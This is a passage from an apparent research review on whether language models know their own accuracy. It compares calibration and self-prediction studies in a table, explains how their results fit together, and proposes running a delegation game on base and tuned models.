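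| Kumaran | Whether stated confidence predicts correctness or commitment | No | AUROC 0.16 higher for commitment |
| Moran and Whiting | Whether the more confident of two models succeeds | Yes | $\tau$ of 0.025 to 0.072 in the reported examples |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a trained model can predict its own short outputs | Yes | 48.5% against 31.8% for Llama |
| Song and colleagues | Whether replies match the model's own probabilities | Yes, allowing for similarity | No advantage |
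| Ashuach and colleagues | Whether hidden states predict correctness where models disagree | Yes | About 5% on facts, none on maths |

Ackerman's positive result and Moran and Whiting's negative one are compatible, because either model A or model B could play the delegate game well by passing on the questions that both find hard. The 5% advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found is also compatible with almost no pairwise calibration, because a trained probe can detect a weak signal that a model doesn't use when it answers yes or no. Binder and colleagues' result is about what a model will write rather than whether its answer will be correct.

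Moran and Whiting require the information to be private to the model, which is stricter than the definition of self-knowledge used so far. Two students who took the same course might forget the same things. Each could find out what they had forgotten by searching their own memory, and each could predict the other's exam results as well as their own. A lack of private knowledge therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores its own state. But without such knowledge, correlations with correctness can't rule out shared difficulty, so researchers have to intervene on that state, as both abstention studies did.

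The delegate game could also help measure the effect of post-training directly. The model only has to answer each question or write one letter to delegate it, so a base model with a few examples in its prompt could probably play. Running the game on a base model and its tuned version, with teammates of varying skill, would show whether tuning changes how well the model chooses which questions to delegate or only how many it delegates.
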